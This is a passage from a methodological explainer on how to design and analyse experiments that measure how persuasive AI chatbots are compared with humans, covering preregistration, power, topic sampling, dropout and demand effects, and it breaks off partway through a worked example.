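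The null result for base models is more informative than most because the researchers had registered the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, an odds ratio of 1.25 for each direction, or about 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56 for the two together. The whole interval lies below 1.56, so the data are evidence against a meaningful effect, at least for a single three-minute chat. The evidence that a balanced conversation has no effect is weaker. Aldahoul and colleagues compared the neutral model with no conversation and found an odds ratio of 1.03, with a 90% interval from 0.84 to 1.27. They noted that the interval includes 1, but an interval can include 1 because it is wide, and this one extends slightly beyond the 1.25 they treat as meaningful elsewhere.

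They had also registered which answers to count. In 391 cases, someone assigned to a chat let the timer run out without typing anything. The main analysis includes these people, because dropping them would leave only those willing to talk. Excluding them would also have been a reasonable choice, and it raises the pooled odds ratio slightly, from 1.48 to 1.58.

### Correcting for many tests

Aldahoul and colleagues used two corrections for multiple testing. For their three main hypotheses, they used Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false positive. The smallest of the three p-values must be below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. If it is, the next smallest must be below 0.025, and if that passes too, the largest must be below 0.05.

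They also tested whether six characteristics of the participants, such as interest in politics or trust in language models, changed how far a model moved their opinions. They tested each characteristic for base models, explicit models and all models together, which makes 18 tests. For these tests they used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. If a larger p-value ends up with a smaller adjusted value, both get the smaller value.

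For base models, the three smallest p-values were about 0.038, 0.040 and 0.041, with the second calculated from the published interval. The correction raises the third to 0.041 × 6 / 3 = 0.082. This is lower than the adjusted values of the other two, so all three end up at 0.082 and are no longer significant. By the published figures, six of the 18 tests had p-values below 0.05 before correction, and one did afterwards.

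The one result that survived correction contradicted the researchers' prediction. They had expected people to move about as much when a model argued against their own party as when it argued for it, but people moved less (odds ratio 0.51, interval 0.31 to 0.83, corrected p = 0.037). The pilot had suggested the opposite, so publishing it would have led readers to believe that models are especially persuasive when they argue against people's own party. The researchers call the new result a reversal that needs replication, since it doesn't survive correction when they analyse base or explicit models separately.

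### When the trial departs from the plan

Salvi and colleagues registered the GPT-4 debate trial on 18 December 2023 with nine conditions, pairing each of three topic clusters with three types of opponent (a human, GPT-4, and GPT-4 with personal data). They added that they might also test human opponents with personal data on some topics if they had the resources. They ended up running this condition on all the topics, which brought the total in the article to 12. They disclose the change in a section on deviations and report the original nine-condition analysis in the supplement.

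This deviation does little damage, because the researchers had mentioned the extra condition in advance and the headline comparison between personalised GPT-4 and ordinary human opponents does not depend on it. However, Salvi and colleagues' working paper called the design "entirely pre-registered", which leaves out that one of its four types of opponent was optional. They also published the working paper's results while 40 debates in the optional condition were still to come. Publishing early can be a problem if the results affect whether researchers continue, but here they completed 150 debates in that condition, as in every other.

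Salvi and colleagues chose their regression partly because their data violated the assumptions of simpler ones. They could check this only once they had the data, which left room for judgement. Researchers can register a rule for this in advance, such as "if the test of this assumption fails, we will use that model instead". In this trial a plain linear regression also favoured personalised GPT-4, so the choice of regression probably didn't create the result.

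Their registration also let the researchers manually review debates and exclude people who used a language model. They looked for signs such as implausible typing speed and ChatGPT's typical writing style, and they knew each debate's condition. A person who argues unusually fluently is more likely to be mistaken for ChatGPT, and removing such people would make the human opponents look less persuasive. The researchers removed only 20 debates for signs of plagiarism or model use, so any bias is probably small. A fixed limit on words per minute would have left less to their discretion.

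Hackenburg and colleagues registered all four of their experiments with expert persuaders and the tournament that selected the best laypeople. They did not register the follow-up survey of September 2026, as they state. By then they knew the original results, so they could have tried several analyses and reported the most flattering. They limited that freedom by inviting everyone back and reusing the registered regressions with the new answers. The follow-up deserves somewhat less confidence than a registered test, but much more than a result found by searching through subgroups.

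The same researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method when they tested whether the AI's advantage varied with 14 characteristics of the persuadees. They didn't correct their registered comparisons between conditions, because they treat each one as a separate question. This doesn't affect their main findings, whose p-values are below 0.001 and would remain significant after a correction for 50 tests. A correction would have mattered if they had singled out individual persuaders. Of their 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, three were nominally better than the AI at the 5% level. If every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such cases, so Hackenburg and colleagues rightly don't claim that these three people are more persuasive than the AI.

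### What registration leaves open

Registration cannot repair a weak design. Without a control group, even a carefully registered trial can't distinguish persuasion from the effects of a change in the news. Registration also doesn't prevent arithmetic errors, such as the miscalculated p-value in the debate trial, which was corrected in September 2026. Nobody enforces the registered plan, so someone has to compare the article with it, which most readers won't do.

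Registration also allows exploratory analysis. Aldahoul and colleagues broke down their pooled result by topic and labelled the analysis exploratory. The odds ratio was 1.68 for taxes, 1.46 for gun control, 1.45 for immigration and 1.23 for policing. All but the last were significant, and would remain so under Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, a researcher who wants to claim that models are more persuasive about taxes than about policing should test that difference directly, with new participants.

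### How many people does an odds ratio need?

The power of a trial is its probability of producing a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For outcomes such as a 1 to 5 rating, the statistician John Whitehead published a formula in 1993 that gives the number of people needed. With two groups of equal size, the number per group is:

n = 6 × (z₁ + z₂)² / [(ln OR)² × (1 − Σp³)]

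Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. OR is the odds ratio the researchers want to detect, and ln is the natural logarithm. The last term depends on how the answers are spread. In it, p is the share of people expected to choose each category, averaged over the two groups, and Σ means the cubes of these shares are added up.

With five equally popular categories, each share is 0.2, and 1 − Σp³ = 1 − 5 × 0.008 = 0.96. The top of the fraction is 6 × 2.80² ≈ 47.1. The debate trial's estimate for personalised GPT-4 was an odds ratio of 1.812, whose logarithm is 0.594:

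n = 47.1 / (0.594² × 0.96) ≈ 140 per group.

For plain GPT-4 the estimate was 1.219, with a logarithm of 0.198:

n = 47.1 / (0.198² × 0.96) ≈ 1,250 per group.

The second logarithm is a third of the first, and because the formula squares it, the trial needs nine times as many people.

The calculation assumes that the groups are equal in size, that each person's answer is independent of the others, and that the same odds ratio applies wherever we cut the scale. It also ignores people's ratings before the conversation, which can explain much of the variation in their final ratings and so reduce the required sample size. The required sample size rises if answers bunch together. It would be about 24% higher with 60% of people at the neutral point, 15% at the point on each side of it and 5% at each end.

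Salvi and colleagues point out that their sample size resembles those of earlier studies, but they did not use a statistical calculation to set it. They had 150 observations for plain GPT-4 and 300 for the human comparison, which give about the same power as two groups of 200. By Whitehead's formula, a trial of that size has 80% power only for odds ratios of about 1.64 or more. If the true odds ratio was 1.22, the trial had roughly a 20% chance of detecting the effect. The formula seems to fit this trial reasonably well, since it predicts an interval from −14% to +72% around the estimate for plain GPT-4, and the published interval ran from −16% to +77%.

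To show that two persuaders are equally effective, researchers have to state in advance the largest difference they would ignore, and then show that the true difference is smaller. Failing to find a difference is not enough. If researchers would ignore any odds ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, they would need about 1,075 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence under the same assumptions, even if GPT-4 and humans were exactly equally persuasive. The debate trial was far too small to show that plain GPT-4 is as persuasive as a human.

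## What should be assigned at random, and whom should the model be compared with?

A trial can mislead, even with thousands of participants, if one persuader has an easier job than another. The difficulty depends on the topic, the side being argued, the person being persuaded and what the persuader knows about that person. If participants can choose any of these, the results may reflect their choices rather than skill at persuasion.

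### Topics and sides

If human persuaders pick their own topics and the model gets whatever is left, the humans will pick subjects they know well, or on which people change their minds easily, and will look more persuasive than they are. Letting persuadees pick does less harm, as long as they do so before the computer assigns them a partner. Persuadees in both groups then discuss subjects that interest them, though the results may not apply to people who would rather talk about something else.

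In the GPT-4 debate trial, every topic came up equally often in each condition. Hackenburg and colleagues chose topics differently in their trials with expert persuaders. A group of elite debaters voted on which UK policy positions they could argue most persuasively, and all the persuaders, including the AI, argued for the ten selected. If this favoured anyone, it was the debaters, so it can't explain why the AI beat them. However, nobody in these trials argued against the ten positions, and the AI's lead might have been larger or smaller on the other side.

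The reason for assigning sides at random is clearest when one side is right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. While taking it, 354 of them chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and 354 chatted with another participant. The other 180 took the quiz alone. For each question, the computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for.

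The researchers measured compliance, the share of answers that matched the persuader's side. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. If persuaders could choose their side, they could always back the correct answer and get about 70% compliance without influencing anyone. With sides assigned at random, a persuader with no influence would average 50%.

| Persuader's side | Claude | Human | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
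|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 | 0.8 to 6.1 |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 | 5.9 to 14.8 |
| Both combined | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 | 4.7 to 10.6 |

Claude's lead over humans was 10.3 percentage points when it argued for the wrong answer and 3.5 points when it argued for the correct one. This does not necessarily mean that Claude is especially good at deception, because humans who argued for the correct answer already achieved 85.1%, which left Claude only 14.9 points to gain. As a share of the possible gain, Claude's lead was larger for correct answers (23%) than for wrong answers (16% of a possible 64.6 points).

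### Persuaders and personal data

People who would choose to talk with a chatbot probably trust chatbots more than people who would choose a human do, so a computer has to assign participants to one or the other at random. Liu and colleagues also randomly chose which participants would be persuaders. Volunteers might have been people who think they are good at persuasion, and the human group would then not have represented ordinary participants.

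Access to personal data should also be assigned at random. If persuadees decide whether to share their age and politics, those who share may be more trusting, and therefore easier to persuade whether or not the persuader uses the data. The debate trial avoided this by collecting the same survey answers from everyone and randomly deciding whether to show them to the opponent. Surveying only the people in the personalised condition would also have been a mistake, because answering questions about your politics may affect how you respond to a political argument.

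A model given a profile might also become more persuasive just because the longer prompt makes it write differently. Researchers could test this by adding a group in which the model receives someone else's profile. If the wrong profile works as well as the right one, tailoring isn't the cause. Argyle and colleagues (2025) instead used a generic message as the comparison, and found that it was not clearly less persuasive than tailored messages or messages that used interaction to get people to think more about the issue.

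### Topics are a sample too

Random assignment makes a comparison fair for the topics in the trial, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about other topics too. If the effect varies from topic to topic, a trial with only one, such as banning cars from city centres, may happen to use a topic on which people are unusually easy or hard to persuade. The usual confidence interval does not account for this.

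Psychologists have long had the same problem with stimuli, the words, faces and stories they show to participants. Wells and Windschitl (1999) recommended using several examples of a category whenever the examples may differ from one another. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed that ignoring differences between stimuli can substantially bias an analysis. They proposed treating stimuli as a sample from a larger population, as researchers already do with participants.

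For a persuasion trial, the corresponding model is:

y = α_j + δ_j × T + e

Here y is a person's final rating on topic j, and T is 1 if they talked with the persuader and 0 if they had a control conversation. The average rating after a control conversation is α_j, the effect of persuasion on that topic is δ_j, and e covers differences between individuals. The effects δ_j are assumed to follow a bell curve. Its mean is the typical effect, and its standard deviation, σ, is how much the effect varies between topics.

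With two groups of equal size, N people in total and J topics, the standard error of the typical effect is approximately:

√(4s² / N + σ² / J)

where s is the standard deviation of ratings within a group. More people reduce the first term, but only more topics reduce the second. Suppose a trial has 2,000 people, ratings have a standard deviation of 20 after adjusting for first ratings, and effects vary between topics with a standard deviation of 4 points:

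| Topics | People per topic | 95% interval for the typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | estimate ± 8.0 points |
| 4 | 500 | estimate ± 4.3 points |
| 10 | 200 | estimate ± 3.0 points |
| 40 | 50 | estimate ± 2.1 points |

Ignoring the variation between topics would give an interval of ±1.8 points in every row. With one topic, that interval would contain the typical effect only about a third of the time. With four topics, an interval that accounts for the variation could not be narrower than about ±3.9 points, even with a million people.

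*Topic Sampling* (Rainey, Clifford and Leeper, 2023) recommends drawing about 25 to 50 topics at random from a list of the topics a researcher wants to generalise to, and recruiting 20% to 50% more people than for a study of one topic. Each topic then gets too few people for a precise estimate, but a statistical model combines the topics to estimate the typical effect. In a test case where the effect was the same on every topic, the 90% interval for the typical effect ran from 0.33 to 0.42. In another, where topics fell into two very different kinds, it ran from 0.04 to 0.57. The second interval should be wider because the estimate depends heavily on how many topics of each kind are sampled.

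Researchers can also report how much the effect varies between topics. Clifford and Rainey (2023), in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, suggest giving the standard deviation of the effects and the estimate for each topic, and perhaps testing whether features of the topics predict the size of the effect. In a persuasion trial, one such feature might be how familiar the public is with the issue.

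The statistical model has to let both average agreement and the treatment effect vary between topics. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) found in simulations that leaving out the variation in the effect can lead to "catastrophically inflated" rates of false positives.

By this advice, the debate trial's 30 topics are enough, although they were not a random sample. Hackenburg and colleagues' main analysis adjusts for differences in average agreement between their ten issues but assumes that the AI's lead is the same on all of them. They also estimated the lead separately for each issue. It ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points and was statistically significant on all ten.

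A range that wide across ten issues implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, some of it noise. If the ten issues were a random sample, the interval around the average lead would be roughly ±1.5 points, so the AI would still clearly be ahead. But on a single new issue, its lead could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points.

### Compared with nobody, or compared with a person?

Someone worried about chatbots reaching voters whom no campaigner would have contacted needs a trial with a control conversation, which can show whether a model persuades people at all. A charity deciding whether to replace its fundraisers needs to know whether the model persuades people more than a person would, and a trial with human persuaders can show that.

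Liu and colleagues' trial compared Claude both with human persuaders and with no persuader, since some people took the quiz alone. When the persuader argued for the correct answers, people scored 12.2 points higher than the solo group with Claude and 7.8 points higher with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answers, they scored 15.1 points lower with Claude and 7.8 points lower with a human. Human persuaders' 59.9% compliance rate is enough to show that they had some influence, because it is well above the 50% expected without any. Comparison with the solo group also shows how far each kind of persuader raised or lowered scores.

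The bonuses for human persuaders made the comparison with Claude more demanding. In many earlier trials, humans earned nothing extra for persuading anyone, so a model could have won because the humans didn't try hard. But Liu and colleagues' human persuaders still wrote an average of only 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

We may also learn little about other models from a trial of one. In a follow-up study, Liu and colleagues found a compliance rate of 62.6% for DeepSeek v3, compared with 59.3% for humans. The difference was not significant (p = 0.07), though DeepSeek did better than humans when arguing for wrong answers. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the human figure came from the first study. The researchers compared only the types of question that appeared in both studies, but this doesn't make the two groups of quiz takers comparable, because people weren't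 randomly assigned between the studies.

### From the public to world champions

Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against increasingly skilled humans. The people being persuaded rated a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with their partner for a median of 14 minutes and rated the position again. The AI partners were several leading models, all instructed to rely on facts and information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

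The first human group was 132 ordinary people, who earned £12 an hour and could win a £10 bonus. The second was 87 of the best performers in an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters spent an average of eight paid hours researching the issues and, like the second group, could earn up to £1,000 for finishing first, plus a bonus for each conversation. A separate study tested 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

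| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

In every row, the human effect and the AI's lead add up to about 12.9 points, which is the AI's effect in an analysis that pools three studies. By that estimate, the AI is nearly three times as persuasive as random laypeople and about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters. But random assignment makes groups comparable only within a study. Within the debaters' own study, the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points, with an interval from 4.6 to 7.4.

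The table does not show why some humans did better than others. The selected laypeople had proved their ability in the tournament, but they had also practised for about three hours, earned twice as much per hour and could win larger prizes. Any of these could explain why they did better than random laypeople. The canvassers did somewhat worse than the debaters, perhaps because they had less practice at persuading people in writing.

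For a second study, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching. In two four-hour sessions they chatted with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw how far each of their own conversations had moved the persuadee's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their estimated improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points (95% interval 2.5 to 5.7).

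The AI's lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, and the debaters' own improvement accounts for only about half of that change. The second study had no uncoached debaters, so the estimated effect of coaching comes from comparing the same people at two times, with different persuadees. Coaching a random half of the debaters would have been a better test.

### What if the AI has to write like a human?

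In the second study, the researchers also limited one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It wrote 55 words per message and took 92 seconds to reply, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). It tied with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), which rules out a difference of 2 points in either direction.

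Whether the unrestricted comparison is fair depends on what we want to know. To predict what happens when a campaign uses a chatbot, we should test it at full speed, because the campaign has no reason to slow it down. To find out whether an AI chooses better arguments than a human, we have to give both the same time and space. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that elite debaters and the AI are similarly persuasive in a short message, but the AI can send much more in the same time.

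The restricted AI tied with some of the best debaters in the world, who had prepared, practised and received coaching. Its effect was about 10 points compared with a control conversation, roughly twice that of random laypeople in a different study. Writing more may therefore not be the only reason AI beats ordinary people.

The restricted AI also had the advantage of longer conversations. They averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so it still wrote about a quarter more words per conversation. Persuadees could end a conversation after the second exchange. They may have stayed longer with the AI because they found it more engaging, or only because they were willing to read more from it. The platform also restricted the debaters, who could not paste anything or type while waiting for a reply, to keep out AI-generated text. Outside the trial, a debater could paste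 in prepared paragraphs, which might narrow the AI's lead.

The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered. Testing four versions of the AI, with long or short messages sent quickly or slowly, would separate the two effects.

Even so, we learn more about why the AI is persuasive by randomly restricting it than by looking for patterns in transcripts. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than humans did, and that persuaders who used more of these words got higher compliance. They suggest that Claude's confidence may explain part of its lead. But nobody randomly assigned persuaders to sound confident, so another feature of the same messages may be responsible. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, the AI used fewer such words than humans and was still more persuasive.

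### Unmatched partners and early exits

Random assignment creates comparable groups, but they can become different before the final rating, for example while people wait for a partner. A model is always available, whereas a human may be busy with someone else, so some people assigned to a human will give up. If impatient people leave only the human group, those who remain may differ from the people in the AI group.

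In the debate trial, participants waited to be matched with opponents in batches, so impatience affected every condition equally. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned people as they arrived, and those assigned to a human found a partner less often. They report that this didn't change who they analysed, and that neither the failed matches nor the longer wait altered the AI's lead. Another solution is to assign people only when a human persuader is free.

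People also leave during or after the conversation. Someone who dislikes a persuader's arguments may close the window, and if this happens more often in one group, that group will look more persuadable than it is. In Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude studies, 4.3% to 5.0% of matched persuadees gave no final rating. In the first two studies, this dropout rate differed significantly between conditions and was lower in the AI and control groups.

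Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how much difference the missing people could make. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to an AI and 1,000 to a human, and 970 and 940 of them finish. The AI group contains 30 extra people who, on this method's assumption, would have left if they had talked with a human. We don't know who they are, so we consider the two extremes:

1. Remove the 30 people in the AI group with the highest outcomes and calculate the AI's lead again. This gives the lower bound.
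2. Put them back, remove the 30 people with the lowest outcomes instead and recalculate. This gives the upper bound.

If outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, each removal shifts the group's average by about 1.4 points. A lead of 5.0 points would have bounds of 3.6 and 6.4, so the missing people could not account for it. A lead of 1.0 point would have a lower bound of −0.4, so the missing people could account for all of it.

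The method assumes that assignment affects dropout in only one direction, which here means that everyone who would finish with a human would also finish with the AI. The assumption fails if some people leave because the AI's messages are too long while others leave because humans type too slowly. The bounds also don't account for sampling error, so they need confidence intervals. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the bounds on the AI's main leads over humans were all above zero, so unequal dropout does not explain its advantage.

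### One persuader, many conversations

When one person persuades many others, those conversations are not independent. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give the example of therapists who each treat several patients. If researchers compare two therapies but ignore differences between the therapists, they may credit a therapy with what a few talented therapists achieved. The result may fail to replicate with other therapists.

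The 19 canvassers in Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude study held 975 conversations, about 51 each. If canvassers' true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, the choice of those 19 would add a standard error of 5 / √19, or 1.1 points, however many conversations they held. The study's regression allows for differences between persuaders, which were small in the researchers' first two studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If canvassers vary as little, the choice of 19 adds a standard error of less than 0.2 points. In Liu and colleagues' trial, each human persuader had only one quiz taker, so the problem did not arise.

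Persuadees who take part repeatedly may respond differently as they learn about their partner. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first quiz question and fell by about 1 point with each further question, to about 4 points by the tenth. A trial with a single question would have shown a much larger lead than the average of 7.6 points. Compliance fell significantly only when Claude argued for wrong answers, which suggests that people noticed it was unreliable. Hackenburg and colleagues let persuadees in their attitude studies return for other issues, but the AI also led in the persuadees' first sessions.

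### Do people need to know they are talking to an AI?

The debate trial did not fully settle whether people react partly to their partner being an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell persuadees whether their partner was human. They also didn't ask persuadees to guess, because many took part several times and the question might have affected later conversations. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner could be a human or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

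Neither approach keeps people from guessing whether they are talking to an AI. Someone who receives 300 words within a second will suspect an AI, and the people being persuaded rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more humanlike than the unrestricted one. The restriction therefore changed both how much the AI could write and how human it seemed, and these effects might have partly cancelled out.

Researchers can measure the effect of this knowledge by keeping the message the same and changing only what they tell people about its author. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025, later published in *PNAS Nexus*) did this with 1,601 Americans. Participants read an AI-generated message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups: one was told that an expert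 AI model had written the message, one was told that a human policy expert had, and one was told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Over 90% of people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved.

This suggests that guessing the partner's identity causes little bias in a persuasion trial, although reading one message differs from having a 14-minute conversation. The AI label also described the model as an expert, which may have made it more credible than a plain "written by AI" label would have.

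Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that the EU's AI Act requires labels on certain AI-generated content, and that two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have imposed similar requirements. These labels can tell people a message's source, but this study gives little reason to expect that they will make the message less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand's warnings, which did reduce opinion change, told people that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade them. Learning that their partner may have an agenda may make people more cautious, even if learning that it is an AI makes little difference.

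## How should opinion change be measured before and after a conversation?

Researchers can ask for opinions only after the conversation, or both before and after. Random assignment makes the comparison fair in either case. Aldahoul and colleagues asked only afterwards, while Salvi and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues, and Orchinik and Rand also took a baseline rating beforehand.

### What a first rating adds

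The main benefit of asking for a rating before the conversation is precision. People disagree about banning cars far more than a short conversation is likely to move them, and when researchers compare only final ratings, all of that disagreement counts as noise. Adjusting for each person's first rating can remove much of it. If the first and final ratings have a correlation of r, the adjustment multiplies the number of people a trial needs by about 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the trial needs about 36% as many people.

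A first rating also shows whether the groups started with similar opinions. In a properly randomised trial, any gap is due to chance, so a p-value for it is of little use. But a very large gap may mean the software that assigned people to groups was faulty.

Finally, initial ratings let researchers see who moved and in which direction. Salvi and colleagues needed them to discover that most of their debaters did not move towards their opponent. Asking people afterwards whether they changed their minds is a poor substitute. In one experiment with 965 students, many of those whose answers had changed said their opinions had stayed the same.

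### Can the first rating change the second?

That experiment was one of six that Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) ran to test whether a first rating distorts the result (*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*). Researchers worried that the question might make people think about the issue before the treatment starts (priming). They also worried that people might repeat their first answer to look consistent, which would hide real change, or try to please the researchers (a demand effect), which would usually exaggerate the change.

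Clifford and colleagues compared designs with and without repeated questions, using two samples of students and four of online volunteers. They found no significant difference in the estimated effects, but the estimates were much more precise when questions were repeated. They calculated that a trial needs about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations if it collects only final ratings, and between 200 and 600 if it also collects first ratings. They recommended repeated measures whenever possible, and many researchers have since cited them to justify the design.

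Six experiments could easily have missed a small bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a much larger test, with six classic experiments in three samples totalling 13,163 American adults. They randomly varied whether people answered the outcome question beforehand as well as afterwards. Effects were slightly but consistently smaller among people who answered it beforehand. They still recommend asking it both times in most cases, even in very short surveys where the two questions are close together.

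Asking people for their opinion before a conversation can make a small trial more accurate, even if it slightly biases the result. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, but asking them beforehand reduces this to 9.5. Suppose also that ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and that the ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.8. In a trial of 200 people, the typical error from bias and chance together is about 3.5 points without the first rating and 2.2 with it. In a trial of 20,000 people, it is about 0.35 points without the first rating and 0.54 with it, because a larger trial reduces the error from chance but not the bias.

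It is less clear how well these findings apply to conversations with an AI. Jordan and colleagues used brief treatments, such as a sentence stating that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the US federal budget. A 14-minute conversation gives people more time to forget their first answer, which should reduce the pressure to stay consistent with it, but it also makes the purpose of the study much more obvious.

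### Do people try to please the researchers?

The usual evidence that demand effects are small is *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018). Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, and told a random subset of participants what the researchers expected to find. If people like to confirm hypotheses, those who were told should show larger effects.

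Mummolo and Peterson gave some participants a hint about the hypothesis and told others explicitly what it was. In another version, they told one group that the researchers expected a positive effect and another group that they expected a negative one. Neither version produced consistent evidence that participants tried to give the answers the researchers expected. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the bonus raised the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about war with democracies and by 5 points, a borderline result, in one about welfare. It had no detectable effect on people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics.

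Many participants may not have absorbed what the researchers told them. When asked to pick the hypothesis from a list, 33% of those given no information chose correctly, and in the first survey, stating the hypothesis explicitly raised this by only 14 to 19 percentage points. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) attributes this objection to Sood, who suspects that inattention explains the absence of demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson also think inattention is part of the explanation.

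Participants in a persuasion trial can hardly miss its purpose. Mummolo and Peterson give two more reasons for their result that apply less well here. Their participants saw the treatment embedded in a longer survey, and had no contact with a researcher who might reveal the hypothesis. Someone who has just had a friendly conversation with a chatbot may feel it would be rude to remain unpersuaded, even though the chatbot isn't a researcher.

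Mummolo and Peterson's data allow a rough estimate of how much demand could inflate measured effects. People who had guessed the purpose of one experiment showed effects about 6 percentage points larger in the next, though the difference was not statistically significant. They made up 38% of the sample, so by this estimate demand could have inflated the average effect by at most 2 to 3 points. If everyone in a persuasion trial guessed the purpose, the same reasoning would give 6 points, nearly half of the 12.9 points by which Hackenburg and colleagues' AI moved people compared with a control chat. This calculation is pessimistic because it attributes the whole difference between people who guessed and people who didn't to a wish to please. A second estimate that used more of the data was only 1 point.

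The AI's lead over human persuaders is less vulnerable to demand effects, where participants report the opinions they think researchers want, than its effect compared with a control chat. Participants who argue about a policy can guess the study's purpose whether their partner is a human or an AI, so most of the demand effect should cancel out when the two groups are compared. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that participants who were only trying to please researchers would be unlikely to report the new opinion months later, and some of the shift did last.

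Orchinik and Rand's second study provides some evidence on whether people who talk with an AI report the opinions they think are expected of them. One group read only the general warning, and another also learned which side the AI would take. If people mainly wanted to give the expected answer, learning the AI's side should have moved them towards it. Instead, the second group's opinions changed 3.5 points less than those of people who saw no warning (95% interval 0.1 to 6.9), about the same reduction as with the general warning alone. But some of them may have taken the warning as a hint that they were supposed to resist.

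Researchers can also measure demand effects directly. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) proposed creating these effects on purpose to see how far they can shift the results. In a persuasion trial, researchers could tell a random third of participants that they expect agreement to rise, tell another third that they expect it to fall, and tell the rest nothing. If the conversation has a similar effect in all three groups, a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain it. In a review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

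### Putting both sides on one scale

When persuaders argue for different sides, researchers recode the ratings as aligned agreement, on which a higher number always means closer to the persuader's side. If the persuader argues for the proposition, the rating A stays as it is. If the persuader argues against it, the rating becomes 6 − A on a scale from 1 to 5, or 100 − A on a scale from 0 to 100. For the proposition that the city should ban cars from its centre:

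| Persuader argues | Scale | Raw ratings | Aligned ratings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the ban | 1 to 5 | 2, then 3 | 2, then 3 | +1 |
| Against the ban | 1 to 5 | 4, then 2 | 2, then 4 | +2 |
| For the ban | 0 to 100 | 35, then 50 | 35, then 50 | +15 |
| Against the ban | 0 to 100 | 70, then 55 | 30, then 45 | +15 |

In the debate trial, the persuader was the participant's opponent, so Salvi and colleagues reversed the ratings of people who had to argue for the proposition.

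The recoding assumes that the scale is symmetric around its midpoint. Someone who gives 4 to "the city should ban cars" would have to give 2 to "the city should not ban cars". Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and might give 4 to both. This tendency affects averages of final ratings and counts of how many people ended up on the persuader's side, but not the size of a change, because (6 − final) − (6 − first) is first − final. If each persuader argues for and against equally often, the distortion is about the same for all of them and has little effect on the comparison.

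People in a control group have no persuader, so there is no side to align their ratings with. Researchers can solve this by assigning each of them a side at random, purely for scoring. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided the problem by having every persuader argue for the stated policy.

### Three ways to analyse ten people

Suppose five people talk with a persuasive model and five have a chat about pets. Their aligned ratings on a 0 to 100 scale are:

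| Persuasive conversation | Change | Pet chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, then 44 | +24 | 30, then 38 | +8 |
| 30, then 44 | +14 | 40, then 50 | +10 |
| 40, then 58 | +18 | 50, then 48 | −2 |
| 50, then 56 | +6 | 60, then 62 | +2 |
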